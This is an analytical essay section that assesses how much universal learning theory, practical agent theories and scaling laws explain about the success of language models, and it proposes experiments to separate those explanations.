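### How much credit universal theory deserves

AIXI Labs thinks universal theory could have explained more if researchers had not neglected it. Academic researchers have largely abandoned algorithmic information theory, the study of program length and universal prediction. According to the announcement, which refers to the organisation's position paper, this "may well be the reason" that academic learning theory explains so little about deep learning in practice.

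Some evidence supports this diagnosis. The Bayesian account explains how a network with fixed settings can learn a new task from a few examples, and the results with context trees support it. Many older theories of learning don't address this ability because they assume one task and one source of data. Hutter's prize also tied progress in AI to text compression well before large language models existed.

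But most of this explanation works without Solomonoff's prior. The network in the coin example learned a Bayesian mixture over two coins, and the argument didn't require simpler coins to be more common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network that learns in context inherits the assumptions of its training mixture. If language models work well because people wrote about so many things, their success supports training on broad data much more than it supports weighting every computable environment by its program length. The theorem about sampling programs doesn't change this, because it covers distributions that favour useless programs as well as interesting ones.

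Some of the theory's own developers are cautious about crediting it for modern AI. In their report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, concede that universal theory arguably wasn't the main driver of modern AI and that the theoretical case for scaling current methods up to superintelligence is neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI Labs mentions a possible indirect influence, since some would argue that people who had thought a lot about AIXI played key roles at the companies that scaled up language models. It is hard to tell whether the theory helped them or merely attracted people already interested in general intelligence.

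A footnote to the announcement says that Wyeth's earlier model of what language models could not do "has overall not paid rent in correct predictions". He now thinks advanced AI may arrive quite soon. This is evidence against his earlier model but not against AIXI, since nobody had derived his predictions from AIXI. It suggests that an expert in universal theory can still misjudge what real systems will do. His successful prediction about sequences from the universal prior tested the theory much more directly, but he could learn little from it about which practical tasks language models would master.

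### The practical theories did not produce them either

Language models are no stronger evidence for the practical theories of agents in the earlier sections than for the universal theories. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality applies to a language model as it does to any other program. But their method for building an optimal agent arranges already trained networks in the best order, and it gives no reason to expect that a network trained to predict text would be so useful.

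Wang's theory calls for systems that learn continuously with fixed resources, while developers of language models use an enormous amount of computation in advance and then usually leave the model's parameters unchanged. These models handle far more tasks than any version of NARS has. Wang could fairly say that a language model still has limited memory and time when it answers a question. But that would make his theory compatible with language models after the fact, and universal theorists claim the same kind of credit.

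Supporters of the big world hypothesis have a somewhat better case. They expect an agent that stops learning to fall behind, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the practical limitations of current models, along with very long tasks and robust planning. In-context learning partly makes up for this by letting a model adapt without changing its weights, but only to information that fits in its context. Supporters of the hypothesis therefore identified a real weakness, but the hypothesis did not lead anyone to expect how much a model could do without continual learning.

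Bennett's experiment with binary arithmetic is too small to show whether his rule explains anything about language models.

Most of the progress came from more computation and better algorithms. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three per year. They attribute most of the algorithmic improvement to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

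### Scaling laws

Some modest theories have nevertheless made useful predictions about language models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a network's loss to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. A simple one for the loss *L* after *C* units of computation is

$$L(C)=a\,C^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units give losses of 4, 3.6 and 3.24 bits per symbol. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.9, so the law predicts about 2.92 bits for 1,000 units. Researchers can write this number down before they pay for the larger run, and a result of 3.1 would show that the law had failed.

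Scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, but they have also needed correcting. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used version in 2020, which implied that developers should spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. Two years later, a model called Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little data, and developers began to increase data and network size together. Genewein and colleagues cite other cases in which simple scaling laws fail.

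The formula above must eventually fail because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. If that minimum were 2 bits per symbol, the formula would be wrong by the seventh tenfold increase, when it predicts 1.91. Researchers can add a constant for the minimum, but they have to estimate it from data. Even if the formula predicts the loss correctly, they can't tell from a lower loss which new tasks a model will be able to do.

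Universal theory helps interpret these numbers. In their review, Genewein and colleagues split the loss into three parts: the unpredictability of the source, the extra loss an ideal Bayesian incurs from not knowing the source, and the gap between the network and that ideal. Solomonoff's theorem limits the second part. But the theory doesn't predict how quickly the third part shrinks as a network grows, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding on a training run. Scaling laws estimate this rate but don't explain why their constants have the values they do.

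### Small networks that compress

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tested a different claim, that training for prediction produces a general compressor. They trained small transformers on 165 GB of text, images or sound, and on mixtures of these, to see whether a network could be small enough to beat ordinary compressors even when its own size is added to that of the compressed data.

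A network that is too small predicts badly, and one that is too large takes up more space than it saves. A network with 20 million parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, adds 40 MB, or 4% of a 1 GB file. Genewein and colleagues report in their review that networks of up to this size could beat both general-purpose compressors and those designed for one kind of data. A network trained on text and images also did well on images from a new source.

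However, the small networks generally did badly on kinds of data that were missing from their training. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues contrast this with the large models, which could compress images and sound after training on text. Learning to predict one kind of data therefore did not make these small networks general compressors. The ability seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and about a billion adjustable numbers, although the small and large models also had different training data.

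This modest result covers specified networks and data, and anyone with enough computing power can check it. It also shows why drawing conclusions from small systems is risky. Someone who had tested only networks of up to 20 million parameters might have concluded that text prediction doesn't transfer. The researchers include Genewein and Veness, who have both worked on universal theory, so some people have worked on both sides of the dispute.

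### Experiments that could separate the two readings

Both sides expect larger networks trained on more data to predict better, so further improvement of this kind won't show which side is right. The two readings imply different things about where a network makes its mistakes.

If language models are close to Solomonoff induction, the number of mistakes they make on a new source should depend mainly on the length of the shortest program for it. If they mostly reflect their training data, familiarity should matter more. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their networks did worse on sequences from longer programs. Both views predict this result, because longer programs were also rarer in the training data. A better experiment would use some sources that are simple but unfamiliar and others that are complicated but common. Researchers could do this with small networks, for which they control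 all the training data.

Researchers could also add the outputs of random programs to ordinary training data. Li and Teng give a theoretical reason to expect this to help with important tasks that are rare in the original data. For comparison, another network should get the same amount of extra data from a different artificial source. If the network trained on random programs had a clear and growing advantage on human tasks, that would be strong evidence for the universal reading. If only programs that resembled the test tasks helped, that would support the practical reading.

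Solomonoff induction and transformers differ most clearly in how they handle running time. If two programs have the same length, but one prints a symbol every ten steps and the other every million, Solomonoff induction has the same guarantee for predicting both outputs because it ignores running time. A transformer does a limited amount of computation per symbol, so the slower program's output should be much harder for it to predict unless it learns a shortcut. It should also do better if it can write out intermediate steps before answering, since that gives it more computation.

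If mistakes rose with running time while program length stayed the same, a theory of language models would have to include a limit on computation. Universal theorists could respond by using an existing prior that gives less weight to slow programs. They would then have to specify how much less, which would depend on the machine.
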